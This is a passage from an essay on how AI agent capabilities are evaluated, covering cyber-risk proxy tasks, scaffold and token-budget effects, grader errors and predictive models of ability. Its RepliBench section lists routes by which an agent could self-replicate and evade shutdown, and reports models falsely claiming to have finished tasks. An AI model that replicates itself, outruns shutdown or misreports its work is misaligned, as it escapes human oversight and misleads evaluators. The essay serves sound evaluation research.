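- **Risk models.** Each one combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone without technical expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
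- **Proxy tasks.** These are hacking exercises in which the player has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set covers finding weaknesses, and another covers exploiting them.
- **Results.** The model's scores must stay below those of a human apprentice, and the developer must show that it made a serious effort to get the best out of the model.

The template applies the logic of the weakest step to its proxy tasks, which it treats as adequate if failing either set is enough to dismiss the risk. This is reasonable only if an attacker needs the model both to discover a weakness and to exploit it. But someone without expertise doesn't always need to discover a weakness, because published lists describe thousands of them and many organisations are slow to fix their systems. A model that is poor at discovery but good at exploitation could still be very useful to that person.

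The template does make such gaps easier to find, because each breakdown comes with a separate claim that it is complete. The division into known and new attacks is complete by definition, but the developer has to justify the list of risk models, preferably with help from outside experts, although governments may be keeping some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues assume, without giving evidence, that they have identified everything that makes a proxy task adequate and covered all the main reasons why a test might understate the model's ability. They suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the central difficulty for AI safety cases in general.

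They also list ways the argument could fail, which they call *defeaters*. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Skills might interact, so scores on separate exercises don't reflect what the model can do when it combines skills. An attacker might also get better performance from the model than the evaluator did, for example by training it further on private data.

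This last concern matters in practice. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of work on the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the agent's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text budget that an unimproved one needed. A failure with the weaker scaffold would have been poor evidence of what an attacker could achieve.

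Evidence that models cannot do a task also goes out of date quickly. According to AISI, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023, and the best ones completed half of them about two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete any task meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. An argument that relied on models failing apprentice-level tasks would have been sound for perhaps a year.

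Longer attacks were still difficult for models in 2025. AISI built a *cyber range*, a network of computers on which an attacker has to reach nine goals, and tested models on the first three. Models could increasingly reach the easiest of these, but success rates on the other two remained low. Because each goal was tested separately, deriving the chance of completing the whole attack from these results would require the same assumptions as the milestone method.

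### RepliBench and the ways around it

AISI used step tests most systematically to study whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet without human help. AISI's 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, contains 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks (86 according to a caption in AISI's announcement). The researchers designed it by adapting *fault tree analysis*, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the events needed to cause it.

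They concluded that an agent would need four abilities. The last column below adds ways in which an agent might avoid the tested step.

| Required ability | Example of a test | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Copy protected weights to another server | Use a model whose weights are free to download |
| Obtain money or computing power | Pass an identity check with a forged document | Pay in cryptocurrency, find a human helper, or break into other people's computers |
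| Replicate onto new machines | Install a working copy that can then copy itself | None, since this is the task itself |
| Persist there | Set up a system for controlling many machines | Make new copies faster than people can shut them down |

According to AISI, a model that can't perform all the benchmark's tasks probably can't replicate by itself, so long as the breakdown into tasks is right. But a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, a point that AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats. This is the reverse of a certification test, where a pass is the result used as evidence.

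In a fault tree, what evaluators must show depends on whether events are joined by "and" or "or". An agent that needs both weights and computing power can be stopped if it fails to get either one. But if it can get computing power by buying it or stealing it, evaluators must show that it fails at both. In AISI's tests, models failed the identity check completely, and AISI concluded that they would struggle to open accounts with traditional financial institutions without human help. They were good at handling cryptocurrency and at using the websites of companies that rent out computers. Failing the check would therefore stop an agent only if every possible supplier of computing power required an identity check.

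The first results gave little support to an argument based on a few difficult steps. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If tries are independent, that requires a success rate of only about 7% per try, but ten tries is not many for an agent that can keep trying. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model had a better than even chance in nine evaluations.

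Some of the failures weren't evidence of inability either. Models sometimes claimed to have finished when they had done nothing, ended a run early, or noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. A model that refuses in a test might not refuse in other circumstances, so evaluators can't count such runs as failures when arguing that a model is unable to do a task.

Later models did much better. On a subset of 11 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but still weak at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. By then, the safety argument depended mainly on these later stages. AISI adds that success on its simplified tasks might not carry over to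 real conditions, where an agent would have to complete the stages in sequence undetected.

Some tests of complete replication have been less reassuring. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) cites studies in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves from start to finish. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still judged that loss of control would require AI systems to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, which they could not yet do. Three months later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported that models had replicated themselves autonomously by hacking. This route requires no money or identity check if the agent can take over the machines it runs on.

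Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed pointed in opposite directions. Such findings can conflict less than they seem to if the studies tested different tasks. An agent might be able to copy freely available weights to a poorly protected computer but not to steal its own weights from a well-defended company. Each task needs its own list of required steps, and an agent's inability to do the second is little evidence that it can't do the first.

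AISI's plans for further research include tests of the complete process in realistic security environments. It expects these tests to be difficult to build because real systems are complex.

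## The view that only the assembled agent can be tested

The case for testing the complete process, as AISI plans to do for replication, is that what an agent can do depends on its model, scaffold, tools and compute limit. A score therefore describes the whole configuration rather than the model. On this view, evaluators should assemble the agent they care about, run it on complete tasks, and claim nothing about agents they haven't run. Tests of single skills might still help a developer find faults, but they can't replace a test of the whole agent.

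Scaffolds differ widely. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of coding agents, reports that Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35. One scaffold shows the model its entire history, and another condenses it. Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence once, whereas SWE-agent lets it try something, read the result and try again. The same model therefore gets different information and different chances to recover from a mistake in each scaffold.

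### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

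The main difference was what information Astra retained. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and with it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grew too long, the adapter used *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary.

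OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much here. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced roughly one-sixth as much text.

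Astra's two headline scores came from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

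At the same reasoning effort, Astra's scores in the two harnesses differ by 36 to more than 80 points. Effort greatly affects the score in one harness but hardly affects it in the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 97% has little room to rise. Someone who had tested Astra only with the Provider Adapter would have concluded that its score barely depends on effort.

Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends relying on evaluations that use its own settings, since these best match real use. This recommendation serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also reasonable for a customer who will use those settings.

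The scores become misleading when people compare them across harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

### What a leaderboard can rank

Comparisons of several models in the same scaffold used to be rare. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results on nine agentic benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their models of interest with the same scaffold.

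They therefore built a common system for running agents, which spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines and records the cost and every model call. They used it to run nine models on the nine benchmarks, which cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

They also compared a general-purpose scaffold with more specialised ones on three benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent must reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

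On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, which controls the browser through software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Costs varied more than scores. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their scores differed by only two percentage points.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a larger set of results from the same leaderboard to work out which conclusions the leaderboard can support. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking reflects only lasting differences between the things it ranks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 on every benchmark for complete configurations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone.

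This is good evidence that agentic benchmarks measure configurations well and models much less well. Their formula for ranking models shows why:

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S*/*a* + *E*/(*na*))

Here *M*, *T*, *S* and *E* are variances. *M* is how much the models really differ, *T* is how much their relative strengths change from task to task, *S* is how much those strengths change from scaffold to scaffold, and *E* is everything else. The evaluator runs *n* tasks in each of *a* scaffolds.

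Suppose *M* and *S* are both 1, *T* is 2 and *E* is 3.3. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is about 0.47. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.50, because adding tasks does not shrink *S*. Running the same 50 tasks in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.77. In the real data, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10 on any benchmark, and on Online Mind2Web they would have raised reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

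These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between scaffolds on Online Mind2Web at 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577.

Another of their results counts against the strongest form of the view. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of using just one, raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. Some differences between models therefore persist across tasks and scaffolds, and an average over many configurations can provide information about the model even though each score applies to a single configuration.

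### Do the effects add up?

If a better scaffold added ten points to every model's score, evaluators could test a new model in whichever scaffold was convenient and add ten points to predict its score in the better one. This works only if the effects of model and scaffold are *additive*. If they *interact*, the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model inside it, so no single correction works for every model.

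To distinguish the two, researchers have to run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* with five models and three scaffolds, and published the predictions beforehand. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second splits the work between a planner, an actor that uses the tools and a rater that checks progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before using any tools.

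Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran models on SWE-bench Verified in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. The table shows how much each change of scaffold altered the score.

| Model | Change of scaffold | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ReAct to planner, actor and rater | +27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same | +22.1 |
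| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same | +19.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | +5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Same | +1.6 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent to R2E-Gym | +3.0 |
| Devstral-2 | Same | −28.6 |

The first five rows are for GAIA's harder questions. Opus scored 56% in ReAct, so an evaluator who had measured the correction on Gemini would have predicted about 62% for Opus in the second scaffold. It scored 84%. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview did slightly better in R2E-Gym, where its developers had trained it, while Devstral-2 fell from 63.5% to 34.9%. A correction measured on either model would therefore have been in the wrong direction for the other.

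A fault in Anthropic's service stopped many attempts by the Claude models, and Starace's table leaves them out. If they count as failures, the gain for Opus is 14 points instead of 28. The ReAct scaffold also had a web browser in place of a search function, so the gains don't come purely from the division of labour. The interaction between model and scaffold was still statistically clear however Starace treated the stopped attempts.

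Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions when failed attempts were excluded, but on the harder questions the strongest of these models gained the most from their scaffolds. Evaluators therefore can't assume that this dependence will disappear as models improve.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and divided the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. The scaffold and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation, which leaves up to three quarters for the model. These proportions depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. Adding a very weak model, for instance, would increase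 the share attributed to the model.

No scaffold was best in every case. The model Gemma 4 correctly answered 49% of questions about long patient histories in a scaffold called ZeroClaw and 77% in OpenAI's Codex. On clinical calculations, it scored almost the same in both, with 0.08 and 0.09 out of 1. Wang and colleagues also found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave an answer than in how good its answers were.

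Some evidence suggests that the effects of model and scaffold are additive. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models tested on customer-service tasks, so a scaffold can be generally bad. Another scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, but with 15 tasks and one attempt at each, the gap could have grown from just one task to three.

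*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, such as tool use and planning. Adding up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation, and a formula that included interactions between pairs did no better. This supports the idea of predicting a scaffold's performance from its parts. But the best number of components changed with the task, and the effect of adding more changed with the size of the model. Even if the effects add up well for one model on one task, they may need to be measured again for another model or task.

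Developers may also be able to remove the interaction between model and scaffold through training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports robust performance across several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and links this to training on varied tools and formats. This is a developer's account of its own model, but the explanation is plausible and consistent with the results for DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in one scaffold and did best there. Until such training is common, though, the experiments support assuming an interaction. A method calibrated in a single scaffold, as PACE was, can't predict how another scaffold will affect a given model's performance.

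### How much computing the agent may use

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop a run, usually by setting a limit on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A long task may need many thousands of steps, so a low limit can make a capable agent fail.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models at different token budgets instead of scoring each model once. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least ten million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. Extra compute helped most where the agent could check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations without that kind of feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

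Newer models gained the most from larger budgets. AISI measures the gain using an *80% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. At the current frontier, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

This is another interaction, between model and budget, so no fixed correction can adjust for a low limit. The interaction also distorts forecasts. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60% higher at the higher budget. For example, if a horizon seemed to double every 4.7 months at the lower budget, a 60% higher rate would double it about every three months.

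Kapoor and colleagues found no gain from higher reasoning effort in 21 of 36 comparisons, which seems to contradict this. But they tested older models, and their higher setting for Claude allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than AISI's budgets. AISI's averages also include exceptions, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

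### A 32-step attack

AISI's closest equivalent to a full-scale test is a cyber range called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent has to carry out the whole attack, rather than start each stage from a prepared state.

An agent's success rate on a task with many steps is hard to calculate from tests of the individual steps. On a 32-step task, an agent that passes each step 95% of the time would finish only about 19% of its runs if one failure ended the run, but nearly all of them if it kept its progress and had enough tokens to try again. Testing the agent on the complete task shows which figure is closer to its actual success rate.

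The results depended on the token budget. No model that AISI tested could complete the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI had limited runs to 2.5 million tokens in its earlier work on narrow tasks, and an evaluator who applied that limit here would have reported that none of the models could complete the attack.

Whether the narrow tasks could have predicted this depends on how many tokens AISI allowed. With 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models have a horizon of about 2 hours on these tasks, which suggests that a 20-hour attack is far out of reach. With 50 million tokens, the horizon is 14 hours, so an occasional success at 20 hours would not be surprising.

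The narrow tasks also give a rough estimate of the token budget needed. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens. If it takes two million, a 20-hour task should take 16 to 40 million, which includes the actual threshold of 30 million. If it takes five million, the estimate is 41 to 100 million, which is too high.

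This is encouraging for people who want to predict the whole from smaller tests, but it is a reconstruction after the event, and it does not show where in the attack an agent would get stuck. AISI lists whether lower-budget runs can predict performance at high budgets as an open question, and is working on methods to make such predictions.

### Few runs and a lot of noise

Runs of this length take a lot of compute. The SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues used an average of about 426,000 tokens per attempt to repair a software fault, so one attempt at the cyber range with 30 million tokens uses about as many tokens as 70 of those repair attempts. Ten attempts on the range with each of four models in each of five scaffolds would take six billion tokens. AISI expects a single attempt at a task that takes a person a week to need billions of tokens.

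With so few attempts, the results are imprecise. If an agent completed the range in four of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 12% to 74%. Even a hundred tasks may be too few to show which of two agents is better. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on 100 prompts. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, but the interval for the difference ran from 3 percentage points in NanoBot's favour to 15 in OpenClaw's.

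Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much of this noise comes from the agents themselves. They ran every configuration ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 runs in total. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

One reason is that models choose their words partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely word. The scores still varied at zero because of small differences in how computers carry out the calculations and how the environment responds. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the agent then took a different route to a solution.

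Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a new model that scores three points higher may be no better. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points, but takes ten times as much testing.

The average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym repaired 34.4% of the faults on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it repaired 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. The every-time rate is more relevant to a customer who needs dependable repairs, while the at-least-once rate is more relevant to someone assessing a dangerous ability, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

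Many combinations of model and scaffold also go untested. Across the nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' data, the leaderboard had results for 287 of the 438 possible pairs. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. These gaps matter more when the effects of model and scaffold interact, because an evaluator can't then safely estimate the missing results from neighbouring ones.

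### When the grader is wrong

Testing the whole agent doesn't help if the test accepts the wrong result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. An agent that only returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

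Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had graders that could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded, and seven had faulty tasks, which an agent might pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

Scaffolds can contain errors of their own. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold in τ-bench's official software included examples from the benchmark itself, so the agents had seen some of the test. They noticed this only after paying for the runs, when they used a language model to search records of the agents' actions. The search also revealed eight cases on another benchmark in which agents had found the correct answers online, and several in which an agent used the wrong credit card to book a flight.

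Reading the records serves the same purpose as examining a broken panel to see where it failed. An agent can get the right answer by looking it up, just as a panel can break at the predicted load for the wrong reason, and evaluators can't detect either from the test result alone. They can also run an agent that does nothing before they test a real one, which takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem with τ-bench.

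### What stands behind a wing test

A full-scale wing test provides even weaker statistical evidence than most tests of agents. If only 5% of the wings from a production line could carry ultimate load, a wing chosen at random would have a 5% chance of passing. One success therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 5% of such wings would pass. Three successful proof tests, the number that the military handbook suggests for the most critical structure, raise that minimum to 37%, which is too low to justify flying on that evidence alone.

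Engineers accept the result because the lower tiers have already measured the scatter and the effects of heat, moisture and damage, and because process control keeps later wings similar to the tested one. The full-scale test compares measured strains with calculated ones at hundreds of points, so it can expose an error even if the wing holds. An agentic benchmark usually has no such prediction to check. If its score is lower than expected, it may not be clear whether the model, the scaffold, the budget or the grader is responsible.

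Agents have an advantage over composite structures, because evaluators can copy them exactly and run them thousands of times. When the tasks are short and the customer will use the tested configuration unchanged, testing the assembled agent is probably best, as it is for the bicycle frame and the single unusual fitting. It works less well when the configuration keeps changing, because a new model, a larger budget or a rewritten scaffold calls for a new test, much as a new shape of fitting does.

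For an agent, the equivalent of an overload factor would be a safety margin for better scaffolds than the evaluator tried. It would need the same kind of justification from data on how much scores vary. In the experiments above, the right margin would have been about 37 points for Astra in the Standard harness, 29 for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, and 6 for GPT-5.5 in ReAct on GAIA's harder questions. An evaluator who had run only the first configuration of each could not have known which margin to use.

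## The view that a validated model must connect the levels

An evaluator who can't test every configuration needs a way to predict the results of the untested ones. The view closest to aircraft certification applies the FAA's "analysis supported by test" to agents. It allows such predictions only from an explicit model of how an agent's abilities combine, and only after that model has correctly predicted the results of intermediate-level tests. Under this view, a 95% score on isolated repairs would count as evidence about an agent once somebody had written down how the score enters the calculation and checked the calculation on harder cases.

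PACE doesn't meet this standard. Song and colleagues argue that SWE-bench requires planning, code generation and verification, skills that cheaper tests also measure, but their regression doesn't model how these skills produce a repair.

### Working back from results to abilities

In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues built explicit models of this kind, called *measurement layouts*. A layout describes the demands of each task and the abilities and biases the system might have. Formulas called *linking functions* combine these to give the chance of success.

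They first used results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which simulated agents search a three-dimensional arena for a reward. An agent that misses a small, distant reward may have poor eyesight or poor navigation. If it reaches large rewards at the same distance, poor eyesight is the more likely cause. Bayesian inference, which CerTest used on its C-spar, makes this kind of comparison across all the tasks at once.

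Leaving out bias and random error, the layout for the arena is roughly:

chance of success = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − smallness of reward)

Here σ(*z*) is the S-shaped curve 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose an agent has a navigation ability of 2.5, the reward is at distance 1.5, and its eyesight exceeds the demand by 0.5. Its chance of success is 73% × 62%, or about 46%. If the reward moves to distance 4, the chance falls to 11%.

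Burden and colleagues multiply the chances of success for each ability because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward. If one ability could make up for another, they would instead add the margins between each ability and what the task demands, then apply the curve to the total. The choice matters as much here as it did for a laminate under tension and shear. If an agent's navigation falls 1.5 short of the demand and its eyesight exceeds it by 3, multiplying gives a 17% chance of success, while adding gives 82%.

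The layout covered 68 competing agents and 69 tasks. When Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results on them better than an agent's average score did, at least for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time. The held-back tasks were similar in kind to the others and took place in the same arena.

A harder trial tested *object permanence*, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. One team invented 30 agents with known abilities, and a second team tried to infer those abilities from the agents' results. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent. But it failed to detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible.

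The second team also attributed failures to the wrong ability when the layout omitted the real cause. One agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The layout had no entry for the type of task, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating this ability was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. An evaluator of real agents doesn't know which group an agent belongs to.

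### Demand scales and unfamiliar questions

Designing a layout takes expert knowledge of the tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces much of that work with 18 general scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven measure demands on abilities such as logical reasoning, and five measure demands on knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. For instance, ten easy additions need no more mathematical ability than one, but they give more chances to make a mistake.

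A language model rates the questions using written rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, identifies the model as GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models on them. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the demand is 4.

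A model's profile doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison, whereas PACE's weights depend on its calibration set. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares knowing the profile to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres. That is more useful for predicting her next jump than knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts at unknown heights.

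Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on the ratings and on an estimate of how hard each answer is to guess. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate models.

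| Questions to predict | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Average using a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings help most on unfamiliar questions, where a good theory should help. But on new benchmarks, the predictions get much worse for o1 and most of the other models that reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to missing combinations of demands in their questions and a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. Most current agents are built on reasoning models, so this weakness matters here.

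Microsoft's article about the work, *ADeLe*, claims roughly 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. If the article is using that figure, it misreports AUROC as accuracy and familiar tasks as new ones.

The random forest also lacks some of this view's appeal, because its rule is spread over many trees and is harder to check than an explicit comparison of a model's profile with a question's demands. Zhou and colleagues say that the forest predicts better, however, and it predicts almost as well with six of the scales as with the full set. This fits the evidence that a few abilities account for most of the differences between models.

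Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that only a modest number of their benchmarks involve interaction or adaptive decisions. Two later papers extend the method without closing this gap. One of them, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), adds *propensities* (what a model tends to do) to capabilities (what it can do). That could matter for repair agents such as MiMo and Qwen, which differed in how often they submitted a faulty repair instead of no repair.

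Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on a similar set of abilities. They asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work, but not how much of it a task needs. This is like knowing that shear matters most in a panel without knowing the shear load. They therefore present their scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial, not as a substitute for one.

### Predicting software repairs

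The closest test on agents comes from Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. Using public results from four coding benchmarks, they predict whether an agent will complete a particular task:

chance of success = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

They estimate the difficulty of a new task from the fault report, the existing code, the tests and the reference solution. The baseline in the table is a simple average, such as the share of other agents that solved the task. The ceiling is the same type of formula fitted to all the results, including the ones to be predicted.

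| New element | AUROC | Baseline | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Pairing of a known model with a known scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Whole benchmark: SWE-bench Pro | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Whole benchmark: GSO, on making programs faster | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The result for new pairings is impressive, but AUROC can be high even if the formula misjudges an agent's overall level, because knowing which tasks are hard is enough to reach 0.85. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which the effects of model and scaffold didn't add up. In a separate trial on 30 new pairings, the average error in predicted ability was 0.79. On a task where the agent's true chance is 50%, that error would give a prediction of 31% or 69%. Ge and colleagues also warn that model and scaffold may stop being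 independent as developers train the two together.

The formula can't handle a model or scaffold absent from the data. The difficulty estimates also rely on information that a user with a new fault doesn't have. On SWE-bench Verified, one version's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.79 when it could use only the fault report.

The main limitation for the pyramid is that Ge and colleagues estimated abilities from complete agentic tasks. Burden and colleagues predicted performance on arena tasks from arena tasks, and Zhou and colleagues predicted performance on questions from questions. Each result supports part of the method, but none predicts a working agent's performance from tests of isolated skills.

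### What counts as a miss

Before a test can confirm or refute a prediction, the evaluator has to decide how large an error to accept. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, help with the part of that error that comes from sampling. They sort results into scenarios, such as a bank's support desk with its tools, then tasks within each scenario, then repeated attempts at each task. The uncertainty in an average score has two sources:

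variance of the average = (*B* + *W* ÷ *r*) ÷ *m*

*B* is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task, *m* is the number of tasks, and *r* is the number of attempts at each task. Increasing *r* shrinks only the second term.

In their example, 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts each give an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. The tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so even unlimited attempts at these 20 tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points. An evaluator who used the 2.5-point figure would reject good models of the agent because of ordinary variation between tasks.

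The framework's levels are levels of averaging. It starts from a fixed agent and has no formula for deriving a whole task's success rate from the success rates of its skills. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

### A pyramid for the repair agent

The calendar example can show what the full procedure might look like. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the evaluator measures these success rates on isolated tests of ordinary faults:

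- writing a useful search query: 95%
- choosing the faulty file from the search results: 90%
- writing a test that triggers the fault, given the file: 80%
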